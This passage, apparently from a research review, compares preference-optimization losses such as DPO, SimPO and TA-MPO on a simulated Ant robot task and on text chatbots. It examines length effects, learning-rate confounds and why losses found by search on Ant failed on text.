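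| Loss | Ant, clean | Gemma, DPO-Mix | Gemma, Capybara | Mistral, DPO-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 3450 | 28.9 / 21.9 | 29.2 / 25.3 | 31.0 / 21.7 |
| ORPO | 3087 | 27.4 / 21.5 | 28.2 / 24.2 | 28.0 / 21.1 |
| DPO | 3528 | 30.7 / 31.0 | 37.9 / 32.8 | 32.8 / 29.5 |
| SimPO | 3683 | 32.5 / 25.8 | 27.3 / 23.6 | 28.1 / 22.6 |
| TA-MPO, $t$ | 3577 | 31.5 / 25.0 | 34.2 / 30.0 | 39.6 / 30.4 |
| TA-MPO, $t^2$ | 3625 | 27.8 / 23.2 | 33.4 / 29.6 | 36.6 / 27.7 |
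| TA-MPO, S-shaped | 3352 | 35.4 / 29.1 | 39.4 / 33.8 | 41.6 / 30.6 |

TA-MPO with the S-shaped schedule has the best score in five of the six text cells. Part of the ranking from the robot tasks also holds on text, where DPO beats CPO and CPO beats ORPO in every column. SimPO is the best of the four established losses on clean Ant data, but on text it beats the other three only in raw win rate on one dataset.

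TA-MPO's lead over DPO comes mostly from reply length. With the S-shaped schedule, TA-MPO beats DPO by an average of 5.0 points in raw win rate, but the average length-controlled gap is only 0.1 points. The paper's TA-MPO formula uses total log-likelihoods, without the division by length that keeps SimPO from drifting towards long replies.

The ranking of the schedules did not transfer from Ant to text. On text, the S-shaped schedule comes first, $t$ second and $t^2$ last in all six cells. On Ant the order is reversed, on both clean and mixed-quality data and at every flip rate for which Alfano and colleagues give scores.

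The comparison with SimPO is also flawed, because the learning rates in the final pass were very different. SimPO had three passes of imitation and then one of preference training. The S-shaped schedule has almost the same timing, since its preference weight reaches one half at the end of the third of four passes. But the learning rate for the final pass was $5\times10^{-5}$ under TA-MPO and $5\times10^{-7}$ under SimPO and DPO. With a rate 100 times smaller, about 110 updates may have left SimPO close to the model that imitation had produced. The study reports no text score for imitation alone, so readers can't tell how much SimPO's final pass achieved.

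Alfano and colleagues also used $\beta = 0.05$ for every loss. That is a normal value for DPO, but 40 to 50 times smaller than the values that worked well for SimPO in Meng and colleagues' tests.

That setting also weakens their test of the lesson that a loss should keep widening the gap after the winner is ahead. When they raised SimPO's target margin from 0 to 10, the raw win rate with Gemma rose from 30.5% to 33.6% on DPO-Mix but stayed between 27% and 28% on Capybara. With $\beta = 0.05$ and averaging, a gap of one nat per token gives a scaled margin of only 0.05, so the loss is almost linear at every target they tried. Raising the target roughly doubles the gradient but doesn't change where the loss stops widening the gap.

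Adding a supervised term to SimPO raised the raw win rate on Capybara from 27.5% to 35.1% and made no difference on DPO-Mix. This gives some support on text to the robot finding about supervised terms, though the version with the added term may also have trained at the higher learning rate.

Kim and colleagues provide separate evidence on continued pushing. With a constant $\lambda$, their loss pushes on the margin $m$ with a strength of

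$$\frac{\beta}{4}\left(e^{-(\lambda+1)\beta m} + e^{\lambda\beta m}\right)$$

At $\lambda = -0.5$, the push fades as the margin grows, much as in DPO. It fades more slowly as $\lambda$ rises towards zero, and above zero it eventually grows. A slower fade can help on text too. In dialogue, raising $\lambda$ improved results up to a point. Applying the loss to SimPO on Llama-3-8B raised the length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 55.9%.

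### Why the searched losses failed on text

The losses that an automatic search had found on Ant did badly on text. Those with a fixed logistic shape are variants of CPO and performed like it. One such variant had easily beaten CPO on Ant's noisiest data, but the weights tuned on Ant brought no similar advantage on text. The losses with a searched shape, which include the best ones on Ant, performed poorly. Alfano and colleagues give no scores for either group.

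They suggest that the searched losses overfitted to Ant, where the data cover the relevant states and actions well. The 1,280 pairs contain 2.56 million steps, all by two agents with the same body on the same task, which is also the test task. Even if a loss pushes hard on every pair, the resulting policy still meets mostly familiar states. But text datasets cover only a tiny part of what people may ask and what a model may answer, so pushing hard on 7,000 pairs can change replies to prompts that no pair covers.

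Results from Yan and colleagues fit this account, though they used ordinary DPO. They trained Baichuan2-13B on mathematics problems and measured the share of its answers that GPT-4 gave full marks. Training on pairs sampled from the model itself, which cover what it is likely to write, raised the share from 32.2% to 37.1%, while training on pairs from other sources lowered it to 26.8%. With the 33-billion-parameter version, however, both kinds of data helped, raising the share from 44.5% to 47.5% and 46.6% respectively. The two sets of replies also differed in quality and style, so coverage was not the only change.

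Alfano and colleagues mention another possible cause, which may be simpler. On Ant, the searched functions received a narrow range of log-values, and winner and loser never differed by more than about 6. Two replies of a few hundred tokens can easily differ by 60. A simplified form of the loss found at 30% flips pushes on the margin with a strength of 17 at a difference of 6 and 167 at a difference of 60, while the supervised term stays at 0.82. If the text version used total log-likelihoods, the preference term would have overwhelmed the supervised term.

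Experiments could separate the two explanations. One would rescale the log-likelihoods on text to the range seen in the search, or cap the push outside that range. If the searched losses then did well, range was the problem. Another would keep the range the same but reduce coverage on Ant, by using far fewer pairs or by testing the robot on terrain and starting positions absent from the data. If coverage is the problem, the searched losses should then fall below CPO. On text, researchers could train and test on one narrow kind of request, with many fresh pairs from the model itself, and check whether the same losses recover.

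### Other differences between Ant and a chatbot

Length affects training as well as benchmark scores. Dividing by length changes which replies a loss favours on text but not which runs it favours on Ant, so the same formula can have different properties in the two settings.

A loss that never stops pushing should be safer with discrete tokens than with motor commands, because token probabilities level off while a Gaussian policy's motor command keeps moving. The change from motors to tokens therefore cannot by itself explain why the losses found by search failed on text.

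SimPO's scores with flipped labels on Ant and on text are hard to compare as measures of how badly training failed. On text, a judge compares one reply at a time and each comparison counts the same, so a nonsensical reply lowers the win rate no more than a slightly worse one does. The win rate also cannot fall below zero. Ant's score adds up rewards over 1,000 steps, in which one bad command can lead to many others, and penalties can take the total below zero.

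The starting policies differ most. Ant's original agent had learned one skill, and preference training had to modify it. Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B had already learned from vast amounts of text, but these versions had no chat training, so imitation had to teach them how to answer a request. Every model in Jang and colleagues' comparison could already hold a conversation. A supervised term serves a different purpose in each case, so its value in one is a poor guide to its value in another.
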